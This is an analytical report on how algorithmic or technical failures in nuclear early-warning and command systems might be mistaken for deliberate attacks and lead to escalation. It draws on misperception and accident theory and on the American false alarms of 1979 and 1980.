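# Escalation risk when an algorithmic failure in strategic digital systems is mistaken for a deliberate attack

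## How a technical fault can be read as an attack

Governments with nuclear weapons rely on satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack. This equipment sometimes fails, and some failures look like hostile action. Suppose the navies of two rival states are facing each other in a disputed strait when one state's missile-warning network fails and the backup does not start. The cause could be a bad software update or a cyberattack meant to disable the network just before a strike. The state's leaders do not know which it is, and they cannot easily ask the rival without revealing that their warning network is down.

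The fault itself may not harm anyone. It could lead to war only if people drew the wrong conclusion from it and acted, and the other side then misread their actions. How easily this can happen depends on what the equipment does and how much time people have to check.

### What the systems do

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect and report a missile attack. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the two stages of the American system. Satellites detect the infrared signal of a missile's engine in the first minutes of flight. Ground radars, at sites that include Alaska, Britain and Greenland, then track the missile through the middle of its flight. This pairing is officially called "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*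 (2026) explains as the use of two independent sources that work by different physics. Reflected sunlight can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, as it did with a Soviet one in 1983, but it does not show up on radar.

Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide on and transmit orders about nuclear weapons. NC3 also supports planning, the direction of forces in action and their upkeep. By some estimates the American version has about 250 components on the ground, in the air and in space, and it was built piecemeal over decades. It must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without his authority, which Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. These demands conflict, because every safeguard against an unauthorised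 launch could also malfunction and block a real order.

Most of these components also serve conventional forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, call this overlap "entanglement" and worry that it makes misperception in a crisis more likely. A state that loses a shared communications link cannot tell from the loss alone whether someone was targeting its navy or its nuclear deterrent. Layouts vary by country. India and Pakistan concentrate command in fewer hubs, closer to their political centres, which raises the concern that one failure could disable much of the command system.

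Automated cyber defence software protects the networks that strategic systems run on. It watches traffic for signs of intrusion and can block a connection or cut off a machine before anyone has looked at the evidence. There is good reason to let it act alone, because malicious code can spread faster than a person can read an alert. But the software can also mistake ordinary traffic for an intrusion, leaving operators with a dead network and a log full of intrusion alerts. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) raises the related concern that automation in general can tighten the coupling between the parts of a system, so that one action sets off the next with little opportunity for a person to step in.

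### Why there is so little time to check

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the American response. Satellites detect the engine plume after one minute. By minute four, the warning teams must state how confident they are that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president, who hears the military options at about minute nine or ten and can deliberate until about minute 17. Transmitting the order, authenticating it and firing the land-based missiles takes the next ten minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

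That leaves about seven minutes for the decision itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces reports that analysts give a similar estimate of less than ten minutes. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk, allots only two minutes to launching a land-based missile, which leaves up to 28 minutes for warning and decision together, compared with Blair's 17. On Blair's schedule, the ground radars that provide the second check detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. If they report at minute 15, he has two minutes to decide with both readings.

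A submarine can fire from much closer. Blair's times for American submarine missiles imply a flight of between 10 and 25 minutes. On the schedule above, a missile that lands after 15 minutes arrives while the president is still deciding.

However, the deadline binds only a government that wants to launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has landed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) traces the American option to a Cold War fear that a Soviet strike would destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* objects that the United States does not rely on launch on warning and that the president has other choices. Blair's timeline partly supports this objection. American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40,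 after the first warheads have hit, so a president who waits can still retaliate but risks losing the land-based missiles and perhaps the ability to give orders. A government that doubts its forces would survive a first strike has less reason to wait, and some Russian analysts have argued for launch on warning on that ground.

### From fault to escalation

A technical fault can escalate into a military clash in five steps: a system fails, the failure produces a signal, a state interprets the signal, the state responds, and its rival interprets the response. Escalation can stop at any step.

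Reliable design, spare components and careful procedures are the first safeguard against faults. They make faults rarer but do not eliminate them. Horowitz and colleagues recall eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some of their communications in 2007 when they crossed the international date line. The cause was a software malfunction, not an attack.

A fault becomes dangerous when it produces a signal that resembles an attack. Comparing satellite and radar data filters out errors that arise in a single sensor, but other errors can get past this check. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND analysis of how a misread event could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, shows how. A fault can occur in the computers that handle data from both sensors, as when a chip failed at the North American air-defence command in 1980. Both sensors can also detect a real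 object that looks like a nuclear missile, such as an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. The comparison also fails when screens go blank, because there is no data to compare.

Somebody then has to decide what the signal means. A sceptical crew, a working sensor elsewhere or a few minutes' delay can stop a false alarm here. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely, and so does a crisis. Barrett sets out the route to a mistaken launch as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could produce it. In quiet times, a false alarm has to be at least moderately serious to move up the tree, because operators can clear up the minor ones. During a crisis, minor ones can move up too, whenever checking them would take longer than leaders can wait. Leaders are also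 readier to believe a warning during a crisis. Some of that readiness is reasonable, because the base rate, meaning how likely an attack was before the warning arrived, is higher when two navies are already close to shooting, and this makes the error hard to train away.

A government that believes it is under attack can still choose to wait, put crews on alert, disperse its bombers, hit back in cyberspace, or fire. The milder steps leave time to discover the error, and requiring a person to approve each step helps if that person has the time and information to question the decision. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, suggested gaining time by building better sensors and starting to plan at the first signs of an impending attack.

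The rival did not cause the fault and may know nothing about it. It sees bombers leaving their bases for no visible reason, and plans that buy time for one side may look to the other like preparations to strike. An explanation could correct that impression, but the state with the fault has a motive to keep quiet. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation for the US Air Force, observes that governments find it risky to acknowledge their own vulnerabilities, and a blind warning network is a very serious one. Even an honest explanation may not be believed. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, point out that when a state says a damaging cyber operation was an accident or somebody else's work, the victim may reject the claim even if it is true.

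### Four forms of the mistake

Governments can go wrong about whether anything happened, about what caused it, or about what somebody meant by it.

| Form | What happens | Example | Who is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | A state's own system reports an attack that is not happening | Sunlight on cloud triggers a satellite's launch alarm | The state that receives the warning, about whether there is an attack |
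| Suspected sabotage | A state's own system breaks down and the state suspects an adversary | Warning screens go blank during a naval stand-off | The state with the breakdown, about its cause |
| Unordered action | One party's system acts against another without an order | An automated air-defence battery fires on a rival's patrol aircraft | The victim, about the intention behind a real attack |
| False intelligence | An automated analysis wrongly reports hostile or forbidden conduct by another state | An image-recognition program labels a grain store as a missile site | The state that ran the analysis, about its rival's conduct |

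If leaders wait half an hour after a warning of a missile attack and nothing lands, they know the warning was false. Suspected sabotage has no such time limit, because attribution (establishing who or what caused an event, and whether anyone intended it) can take far longer than a crisis allows. Cortino and Murphy add that a cyberattack on nuclear command could be falsely attributed, so proof of an intrusion would not establish who was behind it.

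An ambiguous warning and a satellite failure can also occur together. In a hypothetical from Barrett, the only Russian satellite then in position to watch the missile fields of the northern United States detects flares that could be missile launches or a fire at a gas plant. Moments later, orbital debris hits the satellite and it stops transmitting. The operators have to ask whether missiles are coming and whether someone has just destroyed the satellite deliberately, and each suspicion makes the other more plausible.

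When a system acts without orders, the result is harder to undo because the damage is real and people may have died. The government responsible knows that it gave no order but has to prove this to people who have good reason to doubt it. The same problem can arise without a technical fault. Szarejko and Arquilla describe state-linked hackers who attack on their own initiative, after which the victim blames the state. When a government is suspected because of false intelligence, it has no incident to explain and may not even know what its rival believes. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), from the Dutch strategic-studies centre HCSS, includes a Russian attack based on erroneous intelligence among its three scenarios of unintentional escalation between Russia and the West.

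### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Accidental escalation is an increase that no responsible authority intended, such as one caused by a malfunction or a bomb on the wrong target. In inadvertent escalation, one side takes a deliberate step without foreseeing its escalatory effect on the other. RAND's example is the advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war although Washington had considered that possibility and dismissed it. In deliberate escalation, leaders know they are crossing a threshold and judge it worthwhile. Barrett uses "inadvertent" differently, for any nuclear war that starts from a misread event, including a false alarm.

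A single sequence of events can include both accidental and deliberate escalation. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the following night, and according to RAND, that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Britain and Germany were already at war, so the case is weak evidence about how wars begin, but it shows that an accident can lead to deliberate escalation within a day.

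The blank screens could involve all three kinds of escalation. The software fault is an accident. The government disperses its bombers as a precaution and does not foresee how this will look abroad, which is inadvertent escalation. The rival concludes that a strike is coming and decides to hit first, which is deliberate. Each kind calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a deliberate step, but they do nothing to prevent a software fault or to restrain a government that does not realise it is escalating. That government needs information. RAND warns that the remedies can conflict, because measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

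### Why the evidence is indirect

No known war between nuclear powers has begun this way. Horowitz and colleagues find no known instance of accidental war of any kind, and the American think tank CNAS (2024) calls truly inadvertent wars rare. Szarejko and Arquilla do count some wars as accidental. They cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that a false warning of a French invasion sparked the Seven Years' War in the eighteenth century, and that army officers staged Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 against the wishes of the civilian government. Part of this disagreement is about the definition of "accidental", since the officers in Manchuria meant to attack and their case is better described as "unauthorised".

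Nobody has observed a war that began when a technical fault was mistaken for an attack, so researchers have to study the question indirectly. They draw on theories of how states misread one another, and on records of false alarms, computer failures and stray weapons that did not lead to nuclear war. They have studied automated trading in episodes such as the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. They have also run war games with people and simulations in which language models play the leaders. Others calculate probabilities or examine how hotlines and similar safeguards have performed. The absence of such a war may mean that a fault is unlikely to escalate that far, or only that few faults have so far coincided with a bad enough crisis.

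## Theories of misperception, accident and escalation

A government whose warning screens go blank during a crisis needs an explanation quickly but has very little evidence. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed several ways in which leaders misread other states, and he developed them in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Two of them apply directly to an unexplained failure. Leaders fit ambiguous evidence to what they already expect, and they see an adversary's conduct as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is.

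### How leaders explain an ambiguous event

Jervis took some of his evidence for the first claim from laboratory psychology. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. Their subjects took longer to recognise these than ordinary cards, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Once a subject had found slight support for a wrong guess, almost nothing could change their mind. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Early-warning crews train to recognise attacks, so they may have a similar tendency. However, Jervis added that nobody could say whether the police students' training made their judgement better or worse overall.

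He did not think people who reason this way are irrational. Nobody could do science or run a foreign policy if they revised their beliefs whenever a fact did not fit. Winston Churchill interpreted each Nazi move in light of his existing view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be right. An officer who already expects an attack may therefore be reasoning soundly when he interprets a blank screen as the start of one.

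The second claim is that outsiders see a state's finished policy but miss the bargaining, muddle and disobeyed instructions behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy. Jervis also proposed that a government injured or threatened by another state's action tends to believe the harm was intended. His later article *War and Misperception* adds that leaders surprised by unwelcome behaviour usually conclude that they misjudged the other state's motives, not its situation.

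Suppose the warning network fails during the naval stand-off. The officers cannot tell the cause from their blank screens, so they rely mostly on their expectations to interpret the failure. Jervis calls the concerns active in a person's mind when information arrives the "evoked set". The officers have spent weeks reading reports about the rival's hackers, so theirs consists largely of fears of sabotage. When a technician finds failed log-in attempts from abroad, the officers see them as confirmation of an attack, although military networks may receive such attempts every day.

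Officers who believe they face a coordinated enemy then connect unrelated events to it. One of the rival's submarines left port the evening before, and a fishing boat has been loitering near a communications cable. The officers are looking for an enemy planner, and one could have arranged all of this. They also know that an attacker would benefit from the loss of warning, which makes it easier for them to believe that an attacker caused it.

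The rival can make the same mistakes when it sees the first government's bombers disperse, and the first government may not anticipate this. According to Jervis, people who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others perceive them accurately.

These claims are hypotheses, as the article's title indicates. The evidence for them comes from experiments on individuals and from episodes that Jervis selected, and he warned that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care. He believed that leaders exaggerate hostility more often than they overlook it, but he based this on his impression of the cases, not a count. His examples come mostly from diplomacy and conventional war. He later wrote with Jason Healey about escalation in cyberspace, and other researchers have run experiments on how people judge intention in accidents.

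### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Jervis described leaders who misinterpret evidence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined the idea that a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, as each side comes to fear what the other fears. He asked whether this could happen even between two rational governments that fully understood their predicament.

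An example with invented numbers shows how a government that prefers peace to war could still strike first. The government counts peace as no loss, a war in which it strikes first as a loss of 60, and a war in which its rival strikes first as a loss of 100. If it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, waiting carries an expected loss of 100*p* and striking a loss of 60. It will therefore strike only if *p* is above 60 per cent.

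Both governments start with an estimate of 10 per cent that the other will attack. A false signal raises the first government's estimate to 20 per cent, which is far too low to make it strike. But it takes precautions, which make its rival more fearful, and the rival's reaction then adds to the first government's fear. If each increase in one side's fear produces half as large an increase in the other's, the first government's estimate rises by 10 points, then by 2.5, then by less than one, and settles at about 23 per cent without an attack. If each increase is instead nine-tenths as large as the one that caused it, the same false signal raises the first government's estimate to about 63 per cent and it attacks. In general, an initial rise of *s* points grows to *s*/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the fraction of one side's added fear that passes to the other.

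Neither government wanted war in either version. The versions differ in how strongly each government reacts to the other, and a crisis is likely to make those reactions stronger. The example also shows why repairing the fault may not be enough. Once the rival has put its forces on alert, the first government has real evidence of danger, and that evidence remains after its technicians have found the bad update.

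The threshold of 60 per cent depends on how much a government gains by striking first. If the loss from striking first were 95 instead of 60, the government would need to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, raise the threshold because they reduce the gain from striking first. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that a country with such weapons would be better able to deal with false alarms and pre-emptive attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends the point to software, arguing that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to take risks with algorithms in its nuclear systems.

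However, Schelling also saw uses for the danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, his essay on surprise attack directly follows a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to confront the Soviet Union with a higher level of risk. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, objects that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a demonstration strike for the start of an all-out attack. This kind of bargaining also makes faults more dangerous, because a government that expects its rival to send messages by taking risks has another reason to read a malfunction as a message.

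### Normal accidents and high reliability

Schelling's process starts with a first signal, and the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why complicated systems will keep producing false ones. His normal-accident theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between one event and the next. In such systems, small failures sometimes combine into large ones that nobody foresaw. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

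Many systems lack one or both properties. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* gives the assembly line as an example of a linear system, where a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with distant parts. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled before rules on separation and narrow routes added some slack.

Perrow also wrote that operators may be unable to understand what is happening for some critical period during a normal accident, and he cited Jervis for the view that people sometimes have to believe something before they can see it. A complex failure thus produces the kind of evidence that people are most likely to interpret according to what they expect, when they have the least time to investigate.

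In the 1980s the analyst Paul Bracken applied the idea of coupling to nuclear forces. The New York Review of Books quotes his judgement that the shift from loose to tight coupling was the greatest single change in those forces in 20 years. Electronic systems could detect a burst of Soviet radio traffic almost immediately and report it to systems coordinated with American forces. Bracken was also concerned that the two countries' warning systems could react to each other. An alarm on one side would then produce activity that set off an alarm on the other, a partly automated version of Schelling's process.

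High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run hazardous technology with few serious accidents. They credit leaders who put safety first, spare equipment, constant training, and letting the people on the spot make decisions. Perrow doubted that good organisation could make up for a dangerous design, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to deal with surprises, but operators of a tightly coupled one need central control, because each operator's improvisation affects everyone else.

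In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear operations. This was a hard test for Perrow's normal-accident theory, since the armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and none had occurred. Sagan still found that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, American personnel made several mistakes that could plausibly have caused an accidental detonation or convinced leaders that a Soviet attack had begun.

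He also used an accident in Greenland to examine how backups can cause trouble. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons used to circle near the early-warning radar at Thule. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack or a breakdown was responsible. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar station, the crash would have destroyed both the station and the aircraft meant to report on it. To commanders in the United States, that could have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

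Adding a safety device also adds a part that can fail or interact with the others. The device can hide small faults until several have accumulated, and people may take more risks because they believe it will protect them. Automated cyber defence, for example, can take down the network it protects. Even *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which doubts that armed forces will automate recklessly, accepts that the elaborate systems for controlling nuclear weapons may fail to reduce the chance of an accident or may even increase it. *Renovating Arms Control through Reassurance*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, warns more broadly that an accidental war might grow out of operations meant to guard against a deliberate attack.

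Sagan's evidence does not completely settle the dispute. Every near miss he found ended without a nuclear war, and a high-reliability theorist can reply that the remaining safeguards worked. His cases are good evidence that unforeseen combinations occur in nuclear operations, but much weaker evidence of how likely one is to get past every remaining safeguard.

### Whether wars start by accident

Many scholars doubt that any war starts this way. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) looked for pre-emptive wars, in which one state attacks because it believes that another is about to attack it. An essay from the Carnegie Council reports that he found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the essay, such wars are rare because governments can seldom tell whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or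 defensive, so they hold back. This is a serious problem for the theory of reciprocal fear, in which uncertainty pushes leaders to act. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from a war.

Some historians go further and deny that accidental wars exist. Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and had difficulty finding one that was accidental. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply his findings to China and the United States. An American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither came close to starting a war. Pottinger and Turpin argue that a mishap can supply the pretext for a war but cannot cause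 one. If Beijing did fight after such an incident, they say, it would be because it had decided the time was right.

Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of war in 1914 both look less accidental on closer study. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that before Pearl Harbor the United States had demanded that Japan give up its conquests, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. Cold War strategists nevertheless treated the attack as a bolt from the blue. Most historians now think that governments chose war in 1914 through a political process, whereas the strategists believed that mobilisation timetables had dragged Europe into it. Schuker (2014), writing in *Time* for the centenary, also rejected the idea that the world had blundered into the war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concludes that analysts should ask what governments could have done politically, both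 in the July crisis and in the years before it. On this view, a software fault matters only if two states are already close to choosing war.

The debate over 1914 is still vibrant, however, according to Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016). The National Interest's *The Great War* agrees that historians now put less weight on accident, but notes that Barbara Tuchman's account of 1914, though mistaken, was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. If so, fear of accidental war may have helped prevent one. Pottinger and Turpin, by contrast, suspect that American anxiety about accidents encourages China to take more risks at sea and in the air.

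The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from conflicts in which leaders had days or weeks to think. In 1914, armies took time to mobilise, and governments could watch one another doing it. Accidental war was rare under those conditions, but it may not be as rare when a president has about seven minutes to decide. However, Washington and Moscow have lived with short warning times for more than half a century without a nuclear war. The prospect of nuclear retaliation also gives leaders a much stronger reason to doubt an alarm than any government had in 1914. Szarejko and Arquilla accept that nuclear weapons can induce caution, but they warn that leaders may be less careful when the next step after a cyber incident is conventional military action.

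A more basic reply is that an accident can contribute even to a war that leaders chose, because their choice can rest on a false belief. Suppose a government mistakes a fault for an attack, considers its options and orders a strike. Blainey could fairly call that war deliberate, but it would not have happened without the fault. The false warning that Sagan blames for the Seven Years' War fits this pattern. Pottinger and Turpin themselves stress that leaders often choose war because of a mistake. Some German commanders in 1914 thought they could largely defeat France within four to six weeks. They were wrong about how a war would end, whereas leaders who believe a false warning are wrong about whether one has begun.

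Leaders can also choose war out of fear. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of 1914 summarises Trachtenberg's argument that German, Russian and French leaders were all thinking in terms of preventive war, fighting now to avoid a worse war later. When leaders think this way, an incident can matter even if it is not the deepest cause. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* compares the conditions surrounding an accidental collision to petrol, because they can turn it into a war. This view is compatible with much of what the sceptics say about politics, but the two sides disagree about whether the war would have come anyway.

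Jervis, Schelling and Perrow together describe a possible route from a fault to a war, and each part of it has some support, but the theories cannot show how often this would happen. Reiter and Blainey counted wars, but estimating the risk would require counting serious faults during crises, including those that led to nothing, and governments keep many of these secret. There is less evidence for newer technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds logical arguments on both sides but not the evidence to decide between them.

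### When leaders dismiss a real attack

Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. On 27 November 1941, Washington told General Walter Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage, which his command regarded as the main danger. Jervis uses the case to show that the same words can mean different things to people with different concerns. The case also shows that a warning system can deliver a message correctly and still fail. The Soviet Union had months of warning signs before Germany invaded in June 1941.

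The tendency to see what one expects explains why a crew might mistake an attack for a fault, as well as a fault for an attack. A crew that has dealt with 20 software faults in a year expects the next strange reading to be another, and is usually right. An attacker who knew this could cause a series of harmless failures before the real attack. Jervis's *War and Misperception* distinguishes two ways in which misjudgement leads to war. In the pattern associated with 1914, states exaggerate each other's hostility, threats make matters worse, and reassurance helps. In the pattern associated with the Second World War, aggressors underestimate how willing other states are to fight, and reassurance may invite an attack.

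Reducing false alarms usually increases the risk of missing a real attack, and vice versa. A commander who requires more proof before reporting an attack will raise fewer false alarms but will miss more real attacks or report them too late. Only better evidence or more time to study it can reduce both errors.

How much proof of hostile intent a government should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Jervis argued that a government might reasonably keep overestimating its rivals' hostility if it thought an unnecessary arms race less harmful than misplaced trust. This comparison changes when the response to a warning is a nuclear launch, because a false alarm could then start the war that the system is meant to prevent.

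Operators can trust warning software too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the opposite problem a "trust gap", in which people rely on a system less than its performance justifies. Operators might then ignore an algorithm that correctly identified a warning as false, or one that correctly detected an attack. Ideally, trust would match performance, but the essay suggests that a little too much doubt could be a useful hedge in missile warning. Operators would also have difficulty judging how much trust is justified, because there are no large records of real nuclear attacks and developers would have to train the algorithm on simulated ones.

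## False alarms in missile warning and air defence

Several early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, though none has ever had to report a real nuclear attack. The best evidence comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when a series of false alarms led to inquiries by the Senate and the GAO, Congress's audit office. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains how the system worked, counts its alarms and reconstructs two of the worst. The US government has since declassified many of the memos and timelines from the period, but the Soviet record is much thinner.

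### How often the alarms went off

Four command posts shared the warning data in 1980. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every sensor. The other three were the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bomber force, the national command centre in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. They received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, but relied on NORAD's analysis for everything else. A duty officer in Nebraska could therefore check a report of submarine-launched missiles against the sensor data, but he had to rely on NORAD to tell him what the northern radars had detected.

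When the data suggested a launch, the duty officers held a conference call called a missile display conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, they held 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, or about one possible threat every five days. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats, or about one possible threat every two or three days. The routine calls mostly had innocent physical causes. Other heat sources can resemble a rocket engine, and a satellite sensitive enough never to miss a missile will detect many of them. Officers also held calls when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor.

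If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started measures to protect the forces. There were four of these in the same 18 months. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened one. A White House chart published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, shows that a threat assessment conference immediately became a missile attack conference if NORAD had medium or high confidence in the threat.

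GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five threat assessment conferences, including one for an alarm on 6 June 1980. But according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm stayed below that level, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

None of the official counts covers the errors that matter most here, in which a computer or communications link produces a warning although no sensor has detected anything. NORAD told the senators that this happened perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such errors before June 1980, so the figure is an impression. Estimates of the probability of accidental war that use the official counts need to allow for these missing errors.

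### Alarms caused by real objects

Some false alarms began when a system misidentified a real object. In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. Staff quickly recognised the report as false.

On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit. The warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off the Oregon coast. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes left before the missile would strike.

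The alarm of March 1980 began when the Soviet navy fired four missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Launches there were not unusual, but early in a flight the warning system can only calculate a range of places where the missile might land, which officers call a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32 Washington time and later ended it. No equipment had broken down, and the GAO warned that similar alarms could recur because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

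### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely displayed a large Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its new computer system on the same machines that processed live warnings, and data from a simulated attack got into the live display.

Pentagon officials told reporters that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still gives this explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion, because the simulation was part of a deliberate test, not loaded by mistake. Nobody could explain how it had reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

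Screens in Colorado, at the Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed 1,400 missiles. The crews of land-based missiles went on high alert, and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president or the defence secretary on board.

NORAD exposed the error by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. A second account from the Union of Concerned Scientists instead credits the satellites, which had not confirmed the attack after six minutes. A National Security Archive headline gives the time as eight minutes but reports that NORAD concluded an attack *was* under way. This is hard to believe, because such a conclusion should have led to a missile attack conference. The headline may have omitted the word "no". Relations between Washington and Moscow were calm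 enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

The Soviet Union learned of the false alarm, and a rival's awareness is the last step in the chain from a fault to a clash. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time. Pentagon officials drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought that language gratuitously insulting, and Moscow called the reply unsatisfactory. The exchange went badly even though both governments knew the alarm was false and had days to write their letters. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the American alert itself or only read about it in the newspapers.

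### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 the device that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random because a 46-cent chip had failed. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so they could not see that their own command post was reporting an attack.

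The first sign came on 28 May, when the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody convened a conference. The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from the declassified records, which do not agree on every detail.

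| Washington time | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | It orders crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | The screen has cleared, and crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
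| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference, and its screen then shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
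| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:58 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told the senators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The posts concluded this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

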